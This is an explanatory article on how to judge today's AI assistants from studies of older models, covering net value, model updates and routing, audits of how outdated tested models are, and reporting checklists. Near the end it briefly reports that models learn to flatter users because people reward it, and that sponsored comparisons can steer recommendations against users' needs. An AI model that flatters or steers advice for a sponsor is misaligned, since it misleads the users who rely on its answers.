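# Judging current AI assistants from studies of older models

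## What an assistant's net value is and how assistants change

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions, drafts text and carries out small tasks for the general public. Its core is a model, a large neural network that a company has trained to produce text. The company adds instructions, tools, a memory of earlier conversations and safeguards. Researchers test assistants for factual errors, flattery and unsafe advice, and run trials to see how assistants affect their users. These studies take months to carry out and publish, and the company has often replaced the model by then. Anyone who wants to know whether a current assistant does more good than harm therefore has to rely at least partly on evidence about its predecessors.

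### Benefit, harm and the alternative

The net value of an assistant is its benefits minus its harms, compared with what people would have used instead. To work it out, divide all use into kinds: homework, questions about symptoms, letters to the landlord, company on a bad evening. For each kind, let s be its share of all use, b the average benefit of one such use and h the average harm, including harm to people other than the user. Let b₀ and h₀ be the benefit and harm that the same person would have had from the alternative. Then, summing over all kinds of use,

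net value = Σ s × [(b − h) − (b₀ − h₀)]

The alternative to an assistant depends on the use. For a factual question it is usually a web search, and for a quarrel with a sister it might be talking to a friend. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other help, in which case b₀ and h₀ are both zero and the assistant only has to be better than nothing.

Studies more often report a flaw rate, such as the share of answers that contain a factual error, which is one component of h. The total harm from errors is roughly their rate times the average harm per error, and the harm per error can vary enormously. A wrong dose of a medicine can do far more harm than a wrong release date for a film. The rate also leaves out the benefit of the good answers, how common the use is, and how often the friend or the web search would have been wrong too.

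An update to free ChatGPT shows why net value is hard to judge. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind it to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its answers to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter. OpenAI published no comparative results on flattery. Errors therefore rose over those three weeks, flattery presumably fell by an unknown amount, and some users got the shorter answers they wanted. Whether net value rose or fell depends on how much weight each change deserves, which error rates don't measure.

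### What can change behind a familiar name

A report that a particular model scored 68% on a particular date stays true, but the general claim that language models score 68% may be false before anyone reads it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses a similar contrast to introduce claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after the model or product has changed. Several kinds of change can reduce claim currency, and only some of them come with a new model or product name.

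The most visible change is the release of a successor, a later model in the same family or product. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users (Tarre, *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT default model with GPT-5.5 Instant*, 2026). It made the same replacement under the label "chat-latest" in its API, the interface for sending requests from a program. OpenAI can change which model that label refers to at any time, so the label alone doesn't identify the model a researcher used.

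Companies also release new snapshots of a model under the same name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version that a researcher can identify exactly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. On 7 October it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an updated version, and it changed the model again on 29 October. A study of "GPT-6 Luna" could therefore concern any of three versions, all less than two months apart.

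Such an update can greatly change a finding, in either direction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model that, by the company's own measurement, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

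An assistant also has a configuration, the settings around the model, which includes the system instruction, web search and memory. The system instruction is text that the company places before the user's first message and can rewrite without changing the model. Tarre reported that with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI changed how the model decides when to search the web and improved its use of earlier chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts. Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got the enhanced memory first. A researcher who sends single questions through the API, with no chat history, is testing something different from what a subscriber with a year of saved chats uses.

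Some assistants pass part of their traffic to another model, which is called routing. Iacono gives an example from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off its safeguards could go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This matters most for safety studies, because their prompts are the most likely to set off a safeguard. An author who believes that every answer came from Fable 5 may be describing Opus 4.8. In October, according to Infobae, ChatGPT also switched Plus and Pro subscribers to the updated GPT-6 Luna once they used up their allowance of GPT-6 messages, so the same person could get answers from two models in one afternoon.

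Finally, companies retire models. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). Iacono dates the release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July, so the model will have been in the product for about five and a half months. In Iacono's audit of 40 papers, the median gap between the release of the newest model tested and the study's appearance was much longer, at 281 days. Once a model has left the product, nobody can check an old finding there under the original conditions.

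### The best model and the model most people get

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. Free ChatGPT users got GPT-6 Luna that day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Luna and the larger Sol as faster and more affordable than Astra. In October, 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) reported a general ranking in which Luna placed behind two other inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

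The gap between free and paid plans has varied. In May both had the same default model, although NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone* noted that only paying users could use the full GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By August the default was GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models* described Luna as the equivalent of the "nano" models in earlier families. The split continued with GPT-6, according to OpenAI's launch text in OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos*. In November only paid plans received GPT-6.2, in a variant of Sol that OpenAI had tuned for everyday conversation, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

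| Change in 2026 | Free users | Plus and Pro, ordinary chat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant by default | Tarre |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | Digital Trends |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | OKDIARIO |
| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna, new version | no change to the main model | Infobae |
| 23 November | no change | GPT-6.2 Sol, chat variant | Mynavi News |

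Even a paying user's model may differ from the one in the published scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its intelligence index, but unwire.hk points out that the evaluator tested the API version at its maximum setting, not the version in the chat window. Tools also differ by plan. In August 2026, free users could have up to three active scheduled tasks, and only higher plans included tasks triggered by events such as an incoming email, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

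A judgement of net value concerns the model that people get, because the formula weights each benefit and harm by its share of use. Homework on the free plan and homework on a paid plan can be treated as two kinds of use, each with its own b and h, but their shares are harder to find. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, with no split by plan alongside that figure. The free model probably reaches most of them, since it seems unlikely that more than 600 million people pay. Subscribers may use the product more heavily, however, so the free model may not account for most of the use. Where the split is unknown, it is safer to judge the two plans separately than to guess at an average.

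### The pace of releases

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model so that models from different years can be compared. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

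Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a study that tested the leading model of its day and appeared a year later would describe a model about 14 points behind the best. That is about three times the difference between o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its successor o3, which scored 147.1 the following April.

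The seven-week figure describes how often the lead changes between companies, though, and most people don't switch assistants each time it does. How often their own assistant changes matters more to them. Free ChatGPT changed about as often. After GPT-5.5 Instant arrived in early May, OpenAI changed the free default at least three more times before the end of October. The index also measures capability, which is only part of what makes an assistant good for its users. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's tests showed improvement on nearly all measures of factual accuracy but a decline on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, according to 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*.

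### An early case: GPT-4 in 2023

The worry that an assistant can change while people are using it predates all of these models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the revised version of the paper, they gave each snapshot 500 prime and 500 composite numbers, asked whether each was prime, and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 fell from 84.0% correct to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. It had also stopped writing out the steps, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to about four.

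The first version of the paper had tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected to this and reported a test on 500 composite numbers. It found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so the apparent collapse was a change in the model's habitual guess. The objection rests on a distinction between capability, which a model acquires mainly in its long and expensive first training, and behaviour, which companies regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost a capability.

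The revised paper, with its balanced set, still showed a large drop. However, the newsletter's composites excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot. That probably explains why the March model did well on the paper's composites and badly on the newsletter's. The revised figures also partly support the objection. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so about three quarters of the large drop came from the June model's failure to follow that instruction.

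The distinction between capability and behaviour makes little difference to an assistant's net value for users. As the newsletter acknowledges, a person whose usual way of asking has stopped working is worse off, even if the model could still do the task with a better prompt. The distinction matters more for prediction, because a later update can restore a good habit that fine-tuning removed, or a bad habit that a company believes it has fixed. An assistant may therefore behave better or worse than an old study found, so the date of a test matters even when the model's name hasn't changed.

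A reader judging a current assistant from an older study can start by comparing what the researchers tested (the snapshot, plan, configuration and dates) with what people get now. The next step is to sort the findings by what would make them go out of date, since an accuracy score may not hold after one release, while a finding about how people come to trust an assistant may hold for years. The reader can then check the record of earlier releases to see whether similar flaws have tended to fade, persist or return. If the record is inconclusive, the reader can repeat a small part of the old study on the current assistant. The last step is to combine the old and new results in the formula, giving every term that is still a guess a range that reflects its uncertainty.

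## How old the tested models are and how well studies identify them

To compare an old study with a current assistant, a reader has to know which model the researchers tested and how far behind it was when the study appeared. Three 2026 audits of published papers all found that the typical study describes a model that newer or better ones had already overtaken. Their figures for the delay differ a lot because they measured different things, and because so many papers omit the model version or test date that anyone measuring the delay has to make assumptions.

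### Model age in days and quarters

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's appearance. Iacono calculated it for 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median was 281 days, with the middle half between 75 and 478 days and the full range from 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. Even a study published soon after acceptance may have tested only old models. One paper appeared three days after its acceptance, when its newest model was already about 287 days old.

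Recent preprints can also test old models. Three preprints in the sample went online on 15 July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old. For 35 of the 40 records, a successor to at least one tested model was already available when the record appeared.

Iacono chose the 40 records to cover many tasks and kinds of publication, so the figures can't be generalized to the whole field. Every record included an OpenAI model, and Iacono coded the records alone, using ChatGPT to help find papers and reconcile dates. The measure is also lenient because it counts only the newest model in each study, even when most of the results come from older ones.

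*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers a much larger set of 11,628 records, dated January 2023 to June 2026, from PubMed, an index of medical research. A program searched titles and abstracts for the names of model families and looked up each family's releases in a hand-compiled table. It could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026, so an average medical study from that spring describes a model from late 2024.

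An abstract often names only a family, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in several versions between March 2023 and the spring of 2025. The program assumed that the researchers had used the newest version available when the paper appeared, although they may have run their tests before its release. This assumption favours the studies by making the tested models seem as recent as possible. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed the earliest version instead, the lag grew about twice as fast.

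Other choices make the measured lag too long. The release table stops at the end of 2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A paper from that spring that tested GPT-5.5 therefore counts as two quarters behind, even though it was up to date. An abstract that mentions only "ChatGPT" counts as a study of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, even if the study used ChatGPT in 2026. The 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, but some of those studies probably tested a newer model.

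### How much of the ageing newer models offset

The mean lag would rise even if researchers kept studying the same mix of models, because once a company stops updating a model family, studies of it fall another quarter behind every quarter. A rising lag therefore doesn't prove that researchers are slow to change models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how fast the lag would rise with an unchanged mix, so that they could compare the actual rise with that rate.

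They first wrote the mean lag in any quarter as a sum over model families:

mean lag = Σ w × ℓ

Here w is the share of studies whose newest model belongs to a given family, and ℓ is the mean lag of those studies. The overall mean lag can rise because ℓ grows as families age, or fall because w shifts towards families with recent releases. To isolate the effect of ageing, the researchers held every w at its 2023 value and let each ℓ change as it actually did.

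Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2023 75% of studies used a model family that had stopped getting updates, and the rest used a family whose newest version was always one quarter old. The lag grows by one quarter per quarter in the larger group and stays constant in the smaller one. If the shares stay fixed, the mean lag grows by 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 quarters per quarter.

The real figure happens to be almost the same. With its 2023 mix of models, the medical literature would have aged by 0.753 quarters per quarter, and its mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by the spring of 2026. The observed slope was 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by moving to newer models is therefore

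1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

or about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 to 65%. A literature that kept its lag constant would score 100%. The result depends somewhat on the starting point: with the mix of models from the first quarter of 2023 alone, the share is about 65%.

One check supports the method. Among studies that named only discontinued families, the lag grew by 1.06 quarters per quarter, close to the rate of 1 expected by definition. Among studies of families with at least one release since the start of 2024, the lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter. The release table's missing 2026 entries may account for some of that growth.

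### Why randomised trials lag furthest

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether assistants help, because researchers assign people by chance to use one or do without it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found only 84 such trials among their 11,628 records, and only 58 of these named a model in the title or abstract. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, the models tested in trials were 4.62 quarters older than those in a reference group of other empirical studies (95% confidence interval 3.62 to 5.63).

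Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag mainly because of the models researchers choose, rather than because trials take a long time. Of the 58 trials, 62% named a family with no new release since 2023, against 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials named a family that was still getting releases, and their lag differed from the reference group's by only 0.02 quarters. The researchers recommend that teams commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, or plan the trial so that they can replace the model.

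The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. It comes from only 22 trials, and the researchers write that the result doesn't rule out some effect of long timelines. When they compared means instead of medians, the models tested in trials were only 1.57 quarters older than those in the reference group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons (p = 0.084).

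The program also counts each study as a test of the newest version in its model family at publication, which removes much of the delay it is supposed to measure. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in mid-2025 counts as a trial of GPT-4.1, with no lag. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4.

The 62% figure has similar weaknesses. A team that began work in early 2023 with GPT-3.5 chose the model that free ChatGPT users had at the time, but it was discontinued while the trial was running. A team that wrote only "ChatGPT" in its abstract is counted in the same group, whichever model it tested. The figure therefore combines poor choices of model, slow trials and vague names, without showing how much each contributes. The advice to plan for a replacement model is still sensible.

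### The capability gap

Age in days or quarters doesn't show how much better the newer models are. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, for example, and Opus was clearly the stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, therefore measured a capability gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

capability gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model tested

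They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical, legal or coding problem. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 of these. The median gap was 10.45 points, the middle half lay between 1.12 and 16.72, and about 17% of papers tested the best model of the day. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

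For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best score on the index rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. The median ranged by field from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

The ECI is a reasonable measure for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Across 53 models, the index correlates at 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. When Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their analysis with Chatbot Arena scores and with the Artificial Analysis index, the median gap was still positive and still growing.

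Epoch AI's index measures general capability, not performance on a particular task, so a model made for a narrow field may score low on it and still be very good in that field. The index also uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, so a study that ran the same model with weaker settings was further from the best available performance than its gap on the index suggests.

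Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell whether a better model would have changed any of the conclusions. They checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. This doesn't support the idea that negative conclusions about AI come mainly from outdated models, but it also doesn't show that those conclusions still hold.

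### How much the assumed test dates matter

The gap between a tested model's score and the best available score depends on the test date, which most authors don't give. The auditors could search the full text of 4,757 papers for a date, and they found one in 877 (18.4%). For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Because the best available score keeps rising, a later assumed date produces a larger gap.

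| Assumed time from test to publication | Median capability gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: 746 papers with a stated date and an ECI score | 3.52 |

The headline figure of 10.45 points is thus about three times the 3.52 points for papers with known dates. One likely reason is that 180 days is too short an allowance for the time between testing and publication. It is roughly the median time from submission to publication alone, which leaves no time to analyse the results and write the paper. At 12.5 points a year, moving the tests back another 200 days would reduce the gap by almost seven points, nearly all of the difference between the two figures. The typical paper would then have appeared a little over a year after its tests.

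The 746 papers that gave test dates may also differ from the rest. Researchers who report their test dates may choose models more carefully. The mix of fields also differs, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and 5% of coding papers did. The audit can't separate these explanations. When a paper's test date is unknown, a gap of 3.5 to 10.5 points on the day of testing seems a fair guess. The estimate of the gap's growth is more secure, since it stayed above 1.8 points a year under every assumption about dates.

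The 14.84-point gap may be the most useful figure in the table for someone reading a study later. It uses the publication date as the test date, so it approximates how far the tested model trailed the best one when the paper appeared, and it hardly depends on when the tests took place. The reader then has to add the progress since publication. At 12.5 points a year, the model tested in a typical paper from a year ago would now be about 27 points behind the best.

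Model names without a version affect these figures, as they do the medical ones. In 810 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, according to the audit. Only 174 of those papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others give only "ChatGPT", which the auditors count as GPT-3.5. When the auditors instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

Identifying models is another weak point of the audit. Two people who read a sample of the abstracts agreed on a paper's main model less often than the audit's plan required. The plan called for stopping in that case, but Gringras and Salahshoor continued and later changed the rule for choosing the main model. They also estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked.

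### Old models, weaker siblings and unknown settings

A tested model can fall short of the best one because it is old, or because the researchers used a cheaper model when the same company already offered a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers in which the tested model's company had a stronger model that was released within 90 days of the tested one and was available at the time of the test. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

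That number is fragile. The auditors counted only papers with a stronger sibling, so the difference had to be positive. In 2,588 of the papers, the siblings were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which qualify as a pair only because the auditors' table dates them exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart and lowers the median to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero.

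A weaker model from the same family may also be the right one to test. GPT-6 Luna is far behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but a study of it still describes what free ChatGPT users have. None of the three audits measured the gap between the tested model and the model people get, which is the gap that matters for net value. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with only affordable models as the comparison, but they lacked the historical prices.

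The configuration can matter as much as the model. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and they can do much worse with it off. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine settings each independently preserve 90% of a model's performance, together they leave 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems. They estimate that nine changes for the worse, including older models, no reasoning and no tools, would lower the score to 9.9%. This figure is only illustrative, because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured steps each also involve a change of model version. Real settings also interact, so their combined effect may differ from the product of their separate effects.

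If a study tested an old model, the reader can look up what has replaced it. If the study tested a weaker model from the same family, the reader can check which plan includes that model now. But when authors don't report the settings, the reader can't look them up, and the result could be too low or too high for the assistant that people use.

### What authors leave out

The audits contain several figures on how often authors identify what they tested. They look contradictory until one sees how strict each standard is.

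| What the authors reported | Share of papers | Where the auditors looked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version, access date, setting or similar detail | 67.8% | title and abstract | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| The same, randomised trials only | 50.0% | title and abstract | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| A dated snapshot or something equally exact | 7 of 40 | whole record | Iacono |
| The test date | 18.4% | full text | Gringras and Salahshoor |
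| Whether reasoning mode was on | 2.2% | abstract | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% | full text | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% | full text | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% | full text | Gringras and Salahshoor |

The medical audit accepted a single detail, such as a version number, as enough to identify a model. Iacono wanted a label that specifies the exact build, which names like "ChatGPT", "Copilot" or "GPT-4o" don't do. A paper can easily meet the audit's looser standard without making clear which model produced the answers.

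Reporting has improved from a low level. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of medical records with at least one such detail rose from 38.4% to 73.5%, and the share of papers with every applicable setting rose from 0.6% to 3.0%. Reporting is better in good journals but still incomplete. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a check by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers published in leading medical journals between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only about half gave the date of the queries, and 6.3% stated whether the model had access to the web. That last omission is serious in a study of factual errors, because an assistant that can look things up may make quite different mistakes from one that can't.

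Abstracts also tend to generalize from one model to all of them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. Someone who reads only the abstract of such a paper may not learn, for example, that the authors tested a small model from two years earlier.

When the test date is missing from a paper, a reader can sometimes narrow it down. The tests can't have started before the named model was released. They usually ended before the journal received the manuscript, and many journals print that date, but reviewers sometimes ask for new tests after it. The company's release notes may show which model the product used between the two dates. If the default changed in that period, the results could come from either model. If the authors wrote only "ChatGPT",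 there may be no useful earliest date, and the safest label is "an unknown ChatGPT model, tested before the manuscript arrived".

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a free web tool, FrontierLag, for papers with a DOI, the standard identifier for research articles. It reports the time lag, the choice of sibling model and the missing settings separately. A result based on an assumed test date needs the same caution as in the audit.

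### What reporting checklists ask for

Researchers have written several checklists to improve reporting. The checklists differ in which studies they cover and how much detail about the model they require.

| Checklist | Studies it covers | What authors should report about the model |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | tests of a named, ready-made model in any applied field | exact version, access route, test dates, choice of sibling, reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software, prompts, sampling settings and number of runs |
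| TRIPOD-LLM | clinical prediction and related medical uses of language models | which model it is, how the team developed and validated it, and its intended use |
| CHART | health advice from chatbots | which model it is and where it comes from |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | language models in medicine | version, end date of the training data, web access, query date, exact prompts and how the authors dealt with randomness in the answers |

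VERSIO-AI is Gringras and Salahshoor's own proposal. Ten of its 13 items concern the model and its settings. The other three cover the scope of the claim, the comparison group, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. TRIPOD-LLM is longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, but much of it concerns developing a model, which is of little use to someone who has tested a finished product.

The auditors disagree about whether the existing checklists are enough. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that several guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, already require authors to identify the model, and that journals only need to enforce them. Gringras and Salahshoor think TRIPOD-LLM leaves out the snapshot, the test date and the reasoning mode. They also argue that no existing guideline covers ordinary tests of ready-made models. That claim seems too strong for medicine, given what MI-CLEAR-LLM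 and CHART cover, but it may well be true of education or law.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three VERSIO-AI items: the exact version, the kind of model the claim is about, and the reasoning mode where there is one. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. Their separate specification for the checklist instead requires the exact version and the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The test date should be compulsory for consumer assistants, because people using a chat window often can't see the exact version, and the date is then the best clue to which model they used.

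### Writing a result by version

Iacono recommends that authors write results as dated observations, with the snapshot, the date and the configuration in the sentence itself. An invented study shows the difference. Suppose that researchers give free ChatGPT 100 written descriptions of medical emergencies, and that it advises urgent care in 80 of them. The abstract might read "AI fails to recognise emergencies". A version-specific sentence would be:

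> Between 1 and 12 September 2026, the free web version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.6 Luna, advised urgent care for 80 of 100 written descriptions of emergencies. Two nurses who read the same descriptions advised it for 91.

The new sentence drops the word "fails" because whether 80 out of 100 is a failure depends on the alternative. The result is poor compared with the nurses', but it might be good for someone who would otherwise have searched the web or asked nobody. A reader in December can also see from the new sentence that the result concerns a model that free users no longer have.

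A reader of an old abstract can replace "AI" with the name of the tested model, add the date and settings from the methods section, and write "unknown" for any missing detail. "AI fails to recognise emergencies" might then become "ChatGPT, version unknown, tested some time before March 2025, missed 20 of 100 emergencies". The revised sentence is weak support for any claim about an assistant in late 2026, however confident the original sounded.

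One sentence can't hold everything, so Iacono also proposes a short model-currency statement, in which authors set out what they tested, what has changed since and whether they have checked the result again. For the invented study it could read:

> **Model-currency statement.** The tests ran from 1 to 12 September 2026 in free ChatGPT on the web, using new accounts with memory switched off. ChatGPT triggered web searches automatically. The product ran GPT-5.6 Luna but displayed no dated snapshot. The central claim is about how the product behaved at that time. OpenAI moved free users to GPT-6 Luna on 7 October and updated that model on 29 October. The authors have not repeated any tests. They saw no sign that another model had answered, but could not rule it out. They will repeat 30 preselected cases when the free model next changes, and no later than 1 March 2027.

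The statement describes the claim because some kinds of finding go out of date faster than others, and Iacono expects findings about a product's behaviour to change quickly. The 30 cases are a bridge test, a small part of the old study that researchers rerun on a successor model.

Iacono completed a statement of this kind for the audit. Iacono had used ChatGPT to help with the work, and reported that it did not show which exact model it was using or whether other models had answered some of the requests. The statement also lists two Google models released in the ten days after the audit's data cut-off. Iacono did not repeat any of the work because of them, since the findings depend on publication and release dates, not on how well any model performs.

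If the invented study were published today, 5 December 2026, its model age would be 149 days, counted from the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. That is just over half the median model age in Iacono's sample, but OpenAI has changed the free model twice since the tests.

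## Sorting findings by what would make them go out of date

The findings of a single study can go out of date at different speeds, so Iacono recommends deciding separately for each claim whether it needs a new test.

### Four types of claim

Iacono sorts claims by what they are about.

| Claim type | Examples | Expected sensitivity to change | What authors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | accuracy, pass rates, "AI can't do this" | high after a major successor or a change in the test set-up | give the model details and dates, and rerun some cases if the conclusion could move |
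| Deployed behaviour | refusals, routing, tool use, speed, cost | high when the product, access route or company policy changes | give the full configuration and say which changes would call for a retest |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | kinds of failure, effects of prompt wording | variable, since a pattern may persist when the score changes | retest typical failures and say which mechanism should carry over |
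| Human and institutional effects | trust, learning, adoption, ways of working | often slower, but not independent of the model | consider whether the effect depends on capability or product design |

The table is a proposal that Iacono developed from the audit of 40 papers. Iacono hasn't checked it against what later happened to real findings, and nobody knows yet whether two reviewers would sort the same claims the same way.

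Even if the table is right, it predicts only how soon a finding may change, not in which direction. It is least helpful for error patterns, whose expected sensitivity it lists as "variable". Predicting the direction requires some idea of what causes the flaw.

### Five causes

The sorting by cause below is this reference's own proposal, and it is as untested as Iacono's.

| Cause of the flaw | What would remove it | Expected pattern across releases |
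|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or skill | a more capable model, or a tool that supplies what is missing | steady decline |
| What training rewards | different feedback or grading in training | swings in either direction |
| Product design and business incentives | a decision by the company about instructions, advertising or memory | change without a new model |
| User behaviour | new habits, or a design that encourages them | slow change |
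| The test itself | a better test | change with the format, even on the same model |

Errors from missing knowledge offer the most hope of improvement, but they may decline slowly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with larger commercial ones. The larger models were much better at identifying a subject, but their error rate on its specific details was only about 25% lower. A web search can sometimes supply those details, so an assistant may improve faster than its underlying model.

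Findings about flattery probably belong mainly under training. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can learn to flatter and display emotion because users reliably reward it. A company that changes how it uses those ratings may reduce the flaw in one release and bring it back in another. Greater capability doesn't prevent such reversals. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at knowing when not to give advice. The paper attributes the drop to training, because the ability could be recovered without retraining the model.

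Product decisions can change an assistant overnight. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours something less suited to the user's needs. A company could start or stop such advertising without changing the model. Users may also have some control. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested.

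Habits such as checking an answer before acting on it belong to the user, so they may not change when a new model comes out. They can still depend on the product. For example, people may check more often if an assistant starts to show its sources beside each claim.

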